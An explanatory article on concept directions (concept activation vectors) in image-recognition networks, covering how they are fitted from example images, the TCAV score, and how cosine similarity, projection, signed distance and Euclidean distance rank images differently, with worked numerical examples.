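# Sorting images by their similarity to a concept direction in a vision model

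## What a concept direction is and what sorting images by it shows

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's activation space, intended to represent something a person can name, such as "striped", "dog" or "lab coat". Researchers compute such vectors for image-recognition networks because single pixels and single neurons rarely match the terms people use to describe pictures. A common way to inspect a concept direction is to score a set of images by how closely each one's activations align with it, sort the images by score, and look at which come first and last. If zebras and deckchairs come first for a "striped" direction, it probably represents something about stripes, but if empty grassland comes first, it more likely represents zebras' habitat.

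### From an image to a list of numbers

An image enters a network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer of the network combines the numbers from the layer before it, using weights learned during training, and outputs a new set of numbers. The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine".

An image's activation vector at a chosen layer is the list of all the numbers the network computes there, which anyone with access to the network can record. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) splits the network into two functions, g for the layers up to the chosen one and h for the layers after it. For an image x, the whole network computes f(x) = h(g(x)), where g(x) is the activation vector. The later layers work only from g(x), not from the pixels, so g(x) is a sensible place to look for traces of a concept.

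These vectors are too long for anyone to read directly. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of the networks discussed here, produces a stack of small grids, which analysts commonly flatten into one list. At a late layer of Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, the stack holds 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 positions, or 131,072 numbers, according to Martin's Cambridge master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019). Schmalwasser and colleagues report 100,352 numbers for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, another standard classifier, and more than a million for one recent model.

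### The idea that a concept is a direction

An activation vector is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Concept directions are based on the idea that a property shifts this point in roughly the same direction whatever else the picture contains. A striped shirt would then differ from a plain shirt in about the same way that a striped sofa differs from a plain sofa. The best-known example comes from language models, where the step from "woman" to "man" is close to the step from "queen" to "king".

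The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, that some features are. The strong version has known counterexamples. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, and the survey also lists a vision model, DINOv2, in which handwritten digits follow a different, non-linear scheme. The weak version has plenty of support, but a result for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

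*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) cautions that a concept may have no consistent direction even when a classifier can separate images with the concept from images without it. A concept direction is therefore a working assumption that needs checking for each concept, network and layer.

### Fitting a direction from example images

Sorting images this way grew out of a method for finding the concept direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) presented the concept activation vector (CAV), a concept direction learned from example images with and without the concept. Kim, Gilmer and colleagues had circulated a first version in *TCAV* (2017).

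Suppose an analyst wants a direction for "striped". She collects photographs of striped things and about as many random photographs, runs all of them through the network, and records their activation vectors at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two sets of vectors apart.

A linear classifier is a weighted sum with a cut-off. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and assigns the image to the striped side if the total is above zero:

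v · g(x) + b > 0

The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary between the two clouds. Moving along the boundary leaves the total unchanged, while moving at right angles to it, in the direction of the weights v, raises the total fastest. This vector v, the normal to the boundary, is the CAV. The constant b only sets where the boundary sits, so it doesn't affect the CAV's direction. Other ways to fit a direction include subtracting the average activation vector of the random images from that of the concept images.

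An analyst can find a direction for a concept that is not one of the network's classes, and does not need to retrain the network. Kim and colleagues used between 30 and 500 pictures per concept. They gathered 30 pictures by hand for "arms", which was not a category in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The contrast images can be random photographs, even though some will contain the concept, such as stripes or the colour green. Martin suspected that this was why his probes for colours rarely exceeded 90% accuracy.

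The procedure is easy to run, but it returns a vector for any two sets of images. Kim and colleagues warned that even a set of random images yields a concept activation vector. One safeguard is to test the probe on images it was not trained on. As a control, Martin trained probes to separate one random set from another, and they learned nothing meaningful. But good accuracy on new images only shows that some difference separates the two sets, and a person has to look at the images to find out what it is.

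### The first sorted lists

Kim and colleagues took a pool of images they had not used to fit the CAV and sorted them by the cosine similarity between each image's activation vector and the CAV. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths.

In one demonstration, the authors sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV derived from pictures of CEOs. The three most similar images were pinstripes, which they connected with the suits and ties a CEO might wear. In the other, they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", and the top three all showed women in neckties. An appendix adds more lists in the same format, with three images from the top and three from the bottom. These include corgis and salmon sorted by "porous", doctors and CEOs sorted by "labcoat", and head nurses sorted by "suit".

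The authors used sorting as a qualitative check that a CAV reflects the concept it was made for, and also proposed it as a way to expose bias in the example images. If images of pinstripes rank high on a "CEO" direction, the likely reason is that many of the example pictures of CEOs showed people in suits. The ranking is then evidence about those pictures and how this network processes them, not about CEOs themselves.

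The demonstration was weak evidence for either use. It consisted of a few pictures without numbers, and three images can't show how often a meaningless vector would have produced an equally plausible story. The "CEO" list is the weaker of the two because the authors linked pinstripes to executives only after seeing the result, and they might have found links for other patterns too. The necktie list is more convincing because a viewer can check whether a woman is in the picture. But a direction that responded to any human figure could have ranked the same photographs highest, depending on how many men in neckties the pool contained.

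Even so, *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes looking at the images most similar to a CAV as "arguably" the most common way to interpret one, and cites seven papers that do so, starting with Kim and colleagues. It also uses the method itself, sorting 100 test images per concept by cosine similarity. *ConceptBasis* (2026) fits 256 concept directions on top of a model trained on images and captions, and defines a direction as "readable" when scores along it rank held-out images by whether the concept is present.

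People have not become more careful readers of these lists as they have grown familiar with them. Martin warned that sorting is open to confirmation bias, because someone who has just made a "striped" direction would like to see stripes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers tend to scrutinise directions that an algorithm found without being given a concept, since those have no name, but seldom question directions fitted to a concept chosen in advance.

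### The TCAV score

Sorting was a side product of the 2018 paper. Its main purpose was to measure whether a concept matters to a network's classifications, and for this Kim and colleagues defined the TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors"). Take all available images of one class, say zebras. For each, ask whether the zebra score would rise if the activation vector moved a very small step along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would:

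TCAV score = (number of images x in class k with ∇hₖ(g(x)) · v > 0) ÷ (number of images in class k)

The function hₖ is the part of the network that turns an activation vector into the score for class k. Its gradient, ∇hₖ, gives the direction in which that score rises fastest. The dot product of ∇hₖ with the CAV, v, is positive when a small step along v raises the score and negative when the step lowers it. Martin worked through a case with 150 photographs of zebras and a "striped" CAV at a late layer of Inception v3. The step raised the probability of "zebra" for 146 of them, so the TCAV score was 146/150, or about 0.97.

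In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret TCAV scores near 1 as a mostly positive influence of the concept on the class, scores near 0.5 as neutral and scores near 0 as mostly negative. They also found that the score is unstable for concepts with little real influence, because each image counts as a yes or a no however small the effect, and tiny fluctuations switch images from one to the other. In such cases, collecting more example images makes the CAV more stable but not the score. Martin had already found in practice that using a different set of random images with the same concept images could change the TCAV score dramatically.

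One small experiment provides some evidence that the TCAV score measures what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. For cabs, the networks still did well, and the TCAV score for the image content was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the image content rose with it. The experiment covered only three classes, but it compared the score with an independent measure of what the networks relied on, a comparison that was never made for the sorted lists.

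### Three questions to keep apart

Someone who looks at a sorted list may want to know any of the following:

1. What does the direction respond to?
2. Is that the concept its maker intended?
3. Does the network use it when it classifies images?

Schnoor and colleagues divide the problem more coarsely, into whether a network encodes a concept, which they judge by the probe's accuracy, and whether the network uses it, which they judge by the TCAV score. Someone inspecting a direction needs to split the encoding question further, because a probe can be accurate and still have learned something other than the concept in its label.

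Sorting images by their similarity to a concept direction shows which images in the pool align with it most and least. The viewer then tries to identify what the direction responds to by naming what the top images share and the bottom ones lack. The answer depends on the pool, since sorting pictures of stripes by the "CEO" direction can only show which stripes align with it most.

The sorted list alone seldom shows whether the direction has captured the intended concept. A direction for "business suit" would plausibly also have put pinstripes first, and one for "woven cloth" might have too. To tell which concept the direction has captured, the analyst needs images in which the candidates appear separately, such as a CEO in a T-shirt or a suit on a hanger.

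The sorted list does not show whether the network uses the concept, because sorting depends only on the activation vectors g(x) and the direction v, not on the later layers h. Scrambling every weight after the chosen layer could make the network classify at random, but the sorted list would stay the same. The TCAV score would change, since it depends on the gradient of hₖ. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) makes the same point about probes in general. A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the concept for its task, and intervening on the activations is the stronger test.

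In his thesis, Martin fitted a CAV for "banded", a texture that is striped in the broad sense but looks quite unlike a zebra's coat, and used it to sort photographs of zebras. He thought the sort worked remarkably well, though he showed only the top three and bottom three images. Yet the CAV's TCAV score for the class "zebra" was 0. Martin took this to mean that the concept was minimally predictive of the class, and suggested that a CAV can carry meaningful information even so. But the concept may instead count against the class, since Schnoor and colleagues point out that the score is 0 both in that case and when a concept has no effect. Either way, a small step along the "banded" direction did not raise the zebra score for any image tested, and a viewer could not have learned this from the sorted photographs.

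## Fitting the direction: examples, layer and method

The order of the sorted images depends on the direction v. To compute v, the analyst chooses the example images, the layer, whether to keep track of where in the image each activation occurs, and the method for turning two sets of activation vectors into one direction. Two analysts who both want a direction for "striped" can choose differently and get noticeably different lists.

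### The example images

The positive examples define the concept, often more narrowly than the analyst meant. Martin used 50 striped pictures, and in many of them the texture filled the frame. A linear classifier fitted to them at a late layer of Inception v3 classified only 44 of 150 zebra photographs as striped. After he added one zebra photograph with stripes only at its centre, the count rose to 136. Some of that increase may come from the constant b, which moves the boundary without reordering the images. But the TCAV score, which depends only on the direction, also rose, from 0.54 to 0.61. An analyst who wants to find stripes on shirts and animals should include pictures where stripes cover only part of the frame.

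How many examples she needs depends on how varied the concept is. Martin fitted directions to 34 positive examples, then refitted them using only four of those examples, chosen at random. Over 50 repeats, the cosine similarity between the new and original directions fell no lower than about 0.75 for "striped" and about 0.6 for "grassland". He suspected that grassland did worse because its pictures have less in common, and their activation vectors were more spread out. A cosine of 0.6 is an angle of 53 degrees, so four pictures are too few to produce a reliable list, and Martin did not recommend using so few.

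The negative examples, usually random photographs, caused most of the instability in Martin's results. Swapping the 50 random photographs moved the TCAV score far more than changing which striped pictures went into training. He measured this with ten sets of random photographs and ten training splits, 100 runs in all, for several ways of fitting the direction. One was the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Another was the mean-difference direction, the average activation vector of the positives minus that of the negatives. The table gives the standard deviation of the TCAV score for "striped" and the class "zebra".

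| Fitting method | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, one training run, 50 negatives | 0.054 | 0.284 |
| Average of 100 SVMs, 50 negatives | 0.021 | 0.166 |
| Mean difference, 50 negatives | 0.012 | 0.085 |
| Mean difference, 500 negatives | 0.010 | 0.042 |

A single score is almost useless when the standard deviation is 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging many SVMs helps because the usual training procedure is partly random and gives different directions even for identical data.

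These figures describe TCAV scores, and a sorted list of images may vary less. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) kept the concept images fixed, drew N random negatives, and fitted the direction (the CAV) with logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. They measured variability by summing the variance of each entry of the CAV over repeated draws. They proved that for large N this total shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many negatives leave a tenth of the variance. But the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in their experiments as N grew, in line with what Schnoor and colleagues found.

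For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the available random photographs into several sets, fitting a direction to each and averaging the scores. Sorting uses the direction itself, so their advice for stabilizing the direction applies instead, which is to use more negatives in each fit. A few dozen may not be enough to help. With logistic regression on images, the variance rose at first and began to fall only after about 200 negatives, and they could not explain why. Their analysis holds the positives fixed, and extra negatives do not make up for poorly chosen ones.

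If the negatives far outnumber the positives, a classifier can do well by calling everything negative, so the analyst should give the rarer group more weight in training. The mean-difference direction needs no such correction because it averages each group separately. It also tolerates mislabelled images. Suppose a share q of the positives are really random photographs. On average, the positive mean μ₊ then moves a fraction q of the way towards the negative mean μ₋, and the difference becomes

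(1 − q)(μ₊ − μ₋)

This vector is shorter but points the same way. The same is true when some of the random negatives happen to contain stripes. When Martin mixed 10 or 50 random images into his 34 positives, the mean-difference direction changed less than the directions from the other three methods he compared.

A systematic difference between the two groups distorts the direction more than scattered errors do. If every striped example is a close-up of fabric and the negatives are ordinary photographs, the direction will also capture "close-up" and "fabric". Negatives that resemble the positives in everything except the concept, such as close-ups of plain fabric, prevent this.

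### The layer

The usual advice is to look for simple concepts in early layers and abstract ones in late layers. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives colours and edges as examples of simple concepts and a band-aid as an example of an abstract one. Later layers build on earlier ones, so a network can respond to edges in much earlier layers than it can to roads.

Martin measured how well probes could detect twelve concepts at eleven points in Inception v3. Accuracy for textures was very high by the fifth point and stayed there. Accuracy for scenes such as "road" started much lower and improved gradually through the network. For colours, it never rose much above 90% at any depth. The results for scenes fit the usual advice. Those for colours and textures don't show that early layers are better, though the texture results do show that late layers are unnecessary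 for textures.

A middle layer is also worth trying for a texture because, close to the output, the texture may be hard to tell apart from the classes it helps to identify. When Martin added increasing multiples of the "striped" direction to the activation vectors of sky photographs at a late layer, the network's probability for "zebra" rose steadily towards 1. Sorting by that direction could therefore partly rank images by their resemblance to zebras, and a second list from a middle layer would help to check this.

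High probe accuracy is a poor reason to choose the last layer, even for object concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted directions for "dog" at different layers of ResNet50, which recognises over a hundred breeds. At most layers, a step along the direction raised the scores of dog breeds more often than those of other classes. At several late layers, the step had no marked effect of this kind, although concepts generally become easier to separate in deeper layers. The researchers think the late directions represented the concept poorly, but they call for more work on this. A practical approach is to fit the direction at two or three layers and compare the sorted lists of images.

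### Whole activation vectors or pooled ones

Each of the small grids that a convolutional layer produces, called a feature map or channel, records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Flattening the grids into one long list gives every channel a separate weight at every position. If z is the activation vector g(x), with entries indexed by channel c, row h and column w, the score is

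v · z = Σ v_chw z_chw

summed over all channels and positions. A probe that learns from stripes in the upper left of its examples adjusts the weights for the upper left, and has to learn about the lower right separately.

Pooling removes this duplication by giving each channel the same weight α_c at every position. The weight can then move outside the sum over positions:

v · z = Σ α_c s_c

Here s_c is the total activation of channel c over the grid. Moving a pattern around the frame doesn't change s_c, except for effects at the image's edges, so the score doesn't depend on the pattern's position. At the late layer of Inception v3 described earlier, the number of weights drops from 131,072 to 2,048.

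Having fewer weights helps because the analyst has few images. With 100 examples and 131,072 weights, a vast number of directions separate the two groups perfectly, and many of them rely on chance features of the sample. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that flattened probes separated the training images perfectly for all 148 object concepts they tried. Pooled probes can still do so, but pooling restricts them to a much smaller set of directions. On new images, pooling raised the accuracy of classifier directions from 82.9% to 84.8% and of mean-difference directions from 80.4% to 82.3%.

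These gains are modest, and for mean-difference directions, the average cosine similarity between different concepts rose from 0.21 to 0.36, so lists for different concepts may share more of their top images. Pooling is also the wrong choice when position is part of the concept, as in "horizon near the top". Summing over the grid still favours large objects, because they activate more positions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest taking each channel's maximum instead, which should also reduce the effect of size, but they did not test it.

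### Classifier direction or mean difference

The two common fitting methods are training a classifier and taking the mean difference. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, and its direction is the weight vector that does this best. The mean difference comes from predicting the activations from the label. Pahde and colleagues, who call the result a pattern-CAV, fit a separate straight line for each entry of the activation vector and take its slope, which is the entry's covariance with the label divided by the label's variance. If the label is 1 with the concept and 0 without, and p is the share of positives, the covariance is p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), so the slope is the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋.

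A two-dimensional example from the same paper shows how the methods differ. Two numbers represent each image. The concept adds 1 to the first and leaves the second unchanged, so the true concept direction is (1, 0). Two kinds of noise also affect the numbers, whether or not the concept is present. One adds a small independent disturbance of variance σ² to each number. The other has variance 1 and shifts both numbers together along the direction (sin τ, cos τ), much as a change in lighting might affect many activations at once.

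Noise of either kind cancels out in the averages, so with enough images the mean difference is (1, 0). The classifier can do better at separation by using the second number. That number holds no information about the concept, but it indicates how much shared noise an image has, and subtracting some of it makes the first number more reliable. Consider directions of the form (1, w₂). The gap between the average scores of the two groups is 1 for all of them, so the best separation comes from the w₂ that makes the scores vary least. Their variance is

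σ²(1 + w₂²) + (sin τ + w₂ cos τ)²

and setting its derivative to zero gives

w₂ = −(sin τ cos τ) ÷ (σ² + cos² τ)

With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, w₂ is about −0.83, so the classifier direction tilts 40 degrees away from the true one, but the tilt reduces the variance of the scores from 0.60 to 0.18. If the noise is Gaussian, a random image with the concept outranks a random image without it 95% of the time along the tilted direction, compared with 82% along the true one.

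The scale of the activations can cause a similar divergence. Multiplying one entry of the activation vector by a thousand also multiplies the mean difference in that entry by a thousand, but it divides the entry's weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by a thousand. Rescaling all entries to a common range before training reduces this problem for classifiers, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip this step.

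They also tested both methods on images where they could add or remove the concept. They pasted timestamps onto photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable beaks and wings. They compared the activation vectors of the same image with and without the concept to get a true direction for that image. They fitted SVM and mean-difference directions at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier. The mean difference was closer to the true direction at every layer on all three datasets, while the SVM generally separated the images better.

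The test suits the mean difference in one respect, because it defines the true direction as a difference between activations with and without the concept. That definition is reasonable if the aim is to know how the concept changes the activations. But the mean difference recovers that change only when other features vary independently of the label. If 99 of 100 car pictures contain a road, the average includes the road at almost full strength. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that the one exception barely affects a mean, whereas a classifier can use it to rely less on roads. In their experiments, mean-difference directions were accurate with few examples but did not improve with more, while classifier directions kept improving.

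If the only goal is to put images with the concept at the top, the classifier is the better default, given enough examples. Pahde and colleagues themselves say it might be the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present. But its advantage depends on the image pool resembling the examples. In the two-dimensional case, a low second number also raises an image's score along the tilted direction. An image at (0, −1.3) lacks the concept but scores 1.08, while an image at (1, 0) has the concept and scores only 1. Images like the first are rare among the examples because the shared noise moves both numbers together, but a pool from another source may contain many.

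The mean difference is preferable when examples are few, or when the analyst plans to use the direction later to measure or remove the concept's influence on the network. In the second case, she should sort by that same direction. The choice may hardly matter for ordinary photographs, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues usually could not tell the two methods' visualisations apart. Sorting by both takes little extra work, and the images that change rank most show where the methods disagree.

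### Directions from outlines, text and clusters

Both standard methods know only that a picture contains a car, not where the car is. When outlines of the objects are available, the analyst can use them as well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shrink each outline to the size of the feature maps, giving a mask with 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. They add up the weighted activations at each position separately,

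φ_hw = Σ v_chw z_chw (summed over channels only)

and train v so that φ is high inside the mask and low outside it. A road beside the car now counts against the direction, because it lies outside the outline.

When images were sorted by a classifier direction for "car", the top results were broad scenes with roads, plants and buildings. The mask-trained direction put large, shiny car parts first. They are large because the score is summed over positions, so metal that fills the frame adds to it everywhere. The mask-trained direction was also the most robust to swapped backgrounds, but its accuracy on ordinary test images was only 63%, or 73% with pooling. Averaging it with the classifier direction raised the pooled accuracy to 84.8%, the same as for the classifier alone. Masks don't help with a concept that has no location in the image, such as "black-and-white photograph".

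Text can replace the example images. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images, maps images and phrases to vectors in the same space. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues extend this to image networks that have never processed text. They use ImageNet to train a linear layer that predicts CLIP's vector for an image from the other network's vector. They then encode a phrase such as "red food" with CLIP and sort images by the cosine similarity between the phrase's vector and the layer's output for each image.

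Lobsters ranked high for "red food", and within the lobster class the uncooked ones came last. A numerical test used 28 labelled attributes from the RIVAL10 dataset. On average, an image with the attribute outranked one without it about 80% of the time. Once the linear layer is in place, each new concept requires only a phrase, so the method suits exploring many ideas quickly. But the concept is defined by whatever CLIP associates with the phrase, and images are compared in CLIP's space rather than the network's own. Converting the phrase into the network's space, which would give an ordinary concept direction, was less effective.

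An analyst may also want to know what a network represents without having a concept in mind. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, start from a single neuron, which they take to be one channel of a late Inception v3 layer. They collect the 100 images that activate it most and group them by the Euclidean distance between their pooled activation vectors. They discard outliers and groups of fewer than five images, then average the vectors in each remaining group and scale the result to length 1. Each scaled average is a concept direction, which a person then names by looking at the images that project furthest along it.

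Neuron 35 responded to both apples and sports, and the method gave a separate direction for each. A third group, three images with a net-like pattern, was too small to keep. The number of directions it finds depends on how far apart two groups must be to count as separate. For a neuron that responded to underwater scenes, one setting separated scuba divers from scenes such as coral, and a looser setting merged them.

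In a test, all eight participants could pick out an image that belonged to another direction derived from the same starting neuron. This is encouraging, but telling a sports picture from a set of apples is not difficult. In the reported results, the grouped images also lie closer to their new direction than to the neuron's own, as expected when the new direction is an average of those same images. The method subtracts no negative examples, so each average also includes whatever most photographs have in common.

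### A first attempt

For a concept that the analyst can illustrate with pictures, the following is a reasonable start:

1. Collect about 50 pictures of the concept in varied sizes, positions and settings, and set a third aside for testing.
2. Draw at least 500 random photographs from a similar source, and set some of these aside too.
3. Record pooled activation vectors at one middle and one late layer.
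4. At each layer, subtract the mean of the negatives from the mean of the positives and scale the result to length 1.
5. Check that the direction separates the test images, then refit it with fresh random photographs. If the new direction differs much from the old one, add more negatives.
6. Fit a classifier direction to the same vectors, giving the two groups equal total weight. Sort the image pool by both directions and look first at the images whose ranks differ most.

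## Scoring the images: cosine similarity, projection and Euclidean distance

To sort the image pool, the analyst has to reduce each activation vector to a single number. Kim and colleagues used cosine similarity, and O'Mahony and colleagues used the projection onto the concept direction. Martin suggested using the distance to the average of the concept's example images. Each score can rank a different image first, even with the same image pool and direction.

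### Four ways to score an image

Let a be an image's activation vector, v the concept direction, and ‖a‖ the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

cos(a, v) = a · v ÷ (‖a‖ ‖v‖)

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, describe cosine similarity as the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. For an image's activation vector a and the concept direction v, it lies between −1 and 1, and its square is the share of a's squared length that lies along v. Doubling every activation leaves the cosine unchanged, so an image with weak activations can score as high as one with strong activations.

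The projection is the dot product with v scaled to length 1:

a · v = ‖a‖ cos(a, v)

Projection measures how far along the concept direction an image lies, so it tends to give higher scores to images with strong activations. O'Mahony and colleagues used it by analogy with single neurons, since a neuron's activation is the projection of the activation vector onto that neuron's axis.

An analyst who has trained a probe can use the signed distance to its boundary. For weights w and constant b, this is

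(w · a + b) ÷ ‖w‖

and it is positive on the concept's side of the boundary. Software for support vector machines usually returns only the numerator, called the decision value. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, sorted images by decision value to find out where a face classifier failed. For the class "old", they trained an SVM to separate the faces that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. Men appeared at the "right" end of the list and women at the "wrong" end, which matched a link between age and gender in the training data.

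Euclidean distance compares the image with the concept mean μ₊, the average activation vector of the concept's examples:

‖a − μ₊‖ = √ Σ (aᵢ − μ₊ᵢ)²

The Euclidean distance sums over all entries, and the image with the smallest distance comes first in the list. This score favours images that resemble the average example in every respect, including respects that have nothing to do with the concept.

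### When the scores agree

Projection and signed distance always rank images in the same order when v is the probe's own direction, w ÷ ‖w‖. The signed distance is then a · v + b ÷ ‖w‖, which is the projection plus a constant. A signed distance of zero marks the probe's boundary, but a projection of zero usually has no special meaning.

The boundary is especially useful for comparing two related concepts. Kim and colleagues suggest training a probe to separate, say, brown hair from black hair, then using the projection to measure which of the two an image fits better. The analyst needs the constant b to locate the boundary between them.

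Cosine and Euclidean distance agree when all the vectors have length 1, a relationship that *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) sets out formally. Expanding the square gives

‖a − v‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 a · v = 2 − 2 cos(a, v)

When the image vectors and the concept direction all have length 1, the projection equals the cosine, and the smallest distance goes with the largest cosine. CLIP's vectors normally have length 1, so all three scores rank the images in the same order.

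That equivalence doesn't extend to Martin's distance to the concept mean. If a has length 1, then ‖a − μ₊‖² = 1 + ‖μ₊‖² − 2 a · μ₊, so sorting images by this distance is the same as sorting them by their cosine similarity with μ₊. The mean-difference direction can differ from the direction of μ₊, so sorting by similarity to it can put the images in a different order.

### Three images, three different winners

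Suppose a layer has only two activations. The concept mean is (4, 3) and the mean of images without the concept is (1, 3). The mean-difference direction, scaled to length 1, is v = (1, 0), so only the first activation relates to the concept. A boundary halfway between the means is where the first activation equals 2.5. The table gives the scores of three images.

| Image | Cosine | Projection | Signed distance | Distance to concept mean |
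|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | 1.0 | 2 | −0.5 | 3.61 |
| B = (8, 6) | 0.8 | 8 | 5.5 | 5.00 |
| C = (3, 4) | 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

Image A ranks first by cosine similarity because its second activation is zero, so its vector points along v. Yet A lies on the "absent" side of the boundary, and its activation for the concept is weaker than in a typical image with the concept.

B ranks first by projection because its first activation is by far the strongest. It ranks last by distance because that activation puts it much further along v than the average example. C is nearest to the concept mean, although it only just crosses the boundary.

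Sorting images by their distance to the CAV itself gives an order that depends on the CAV's length, which is arbitrary. For example, the CAVs (1, 0), (10, 0) and (100, 0) all point the same way but give different orders. The first gives A, C, B, with the shortest activation vector first. The second gives B, A, C, and the third gives B, C, A, the same order as projection. Martin's formula avoids this problem because it uses the concept mean, which is a real location in activation space, not just a direction.

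### Centring the activations

Cosine ranks A first because it measures the angle between vectors drawn from the origin, where every activation is zero. The origin rarely corresponds to a neutral image. Many layers replace negative activations with zero, so their activation vectors have no negative coordinates and share a large common component.

Centring removes this component by subtracting a reference point m from every activation vector before computing the cosine. With the midpoint between the two means, m = (2.5, 3), the cosines become:

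- B: 0.88
- C: 0.45
- A: −0.16

After centring, the sign shows which side of the boundary an image is on, because (a − m) · v is the image's signed distance from the boundary. Centring doesn't change the mean-difference direction, since it shifts both means equally. It also keeps the images in the same order by projection, because it lowers every projection by the same amount, m · v. Euclidean distances to the concept mean stay the same if the analyst shifts that mean along with the images.

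To see what goes wrong without centring, split the projection into the reference point's share, m · v, and the image's own share, t = (a − m) · v. The uncentred cosine is

(m · v + t) ÷ ‖a‖

If m · v is positive and much larger than t, the images with the shortest activation vectors rank first. If it is large and negative, those with the longest rank first. In both cases, the ranking mostly reflects vector length, the effect of which cosine similarity was supposed to remove.

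The common component is sizeable in practice. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped the activations of the vision model DINOv2 into clusters. The average cosine similarity between pairs of cluster centres was 0.298 before centring and −0.001 after it.

The reference point can change the order. Centring on the mean of A, B and C, (4.33, 3.33), gives cosine similarities of 0.81 for B, −0.57 for A and −0.89 for C, so A and C change places. A and C are both below the pool's average along v, but C comes last because its difference from the average is mostly along v, while A's is mostly perpendicular to v. The midpoint of the two means is a better default because it stays fixed when the pool changes and gives the sign a clear meaning.

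Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) centred activations using the average activation of a plain grey image in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They took concept directions from words in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that processes text and images, and compared the directions for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In early and late layers, each direction had a higher average cosine similarity with its own fruit. But from about layer 15 to layer 22, both directions were more similar to white noise than to the photographs, even after centring.

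Averaging activations over the whole image caused part of the problem. When Wybitul and colleagues instead took the highest cosine among the image's patches, the directions matched the right fruit even in the middle layers, though by a narrower margin. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, didn't have the problem with either score. The cosines also varied widely between layers and concepts, so a value of 0.2 means little without a comparison.

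### What the length of an activation vector can mean

Projection is cosine similarity multiplied by the length of the image's vector, so the choice between them depends on whether length should affect the ranking. In some networks, length is related to how clearly an image shows its subject. *AdaFace* (2022) found that in face-recognition models, images with longer vectors tended to score higher on an automatic measure of image quality.

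*A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* (2022) found a similar pattern in photographs of cars. Many of the images with the shortest vectors had characteristic parts of the car cropped out or contained distracting objects. Those with the longest vectors showed cars in good light from helpful angles. The difference also appeared among images of the same type of car, so distinctive car designs don't fully explain it.

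Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, offer an explanation for models trained to give two altered versions of the same picture a high cosine. Changing a vector's length doesn't affect its cosine with another vector, so training pushes the vector sideways, at right angles to itself. By Pythagoras' theorem, a sideways step s makes the vector z longer:

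‖z + s‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖s‖²

Kinds of images that appear often in training get more of these steps and tend to end up with longer vectors. This growth is not guaranteed, because all images share the network's weights and training usually includes a penalty that keeps those weights small.

Draganov and colleagues tested the idea on models trained with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Vectors were slightly shorter for new CIFAR-10 images than for the training images, and much shorter for images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Images with longer vectors were also easier to classify, and people agreed more about their labels.

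*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that unfamiliar images don't always have shorter vectors in ImageNet models. It also reports large differences in length between and within classes. Blank and single-colour images often have short vectors because they produce little activation. Length can also reflect how much of the frame an object fills.

Sorting by projection therefore tends to put images with strong activations first, and these may be clear, familiar views that are easy to interpret. But a blurred photograph of a striped shirt may rank below a sharp photograph with only faint stripes. Cosine similarity corrects for overall strength, but a small change in the activations shifts it more when the vector is short. In the example, adding 1 to the second activation lowers A's cosine by 0.11 and B's by 0.05. So a small fluctuation can put a nearly blank image at the top of a cosine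 list.

### What distances count besides the concept

The squared distance to the concept mean has two parts:

‖a − μ₊‖² = (a · v − μ₊ · v)² + (squared distance at right angles to v)

The squared Euclidean distance between an image and the average example has two parts. The first is the difference along the concept direction, which grows whether the image has more or less of the concept than the average example. The second measures all other differences between them.

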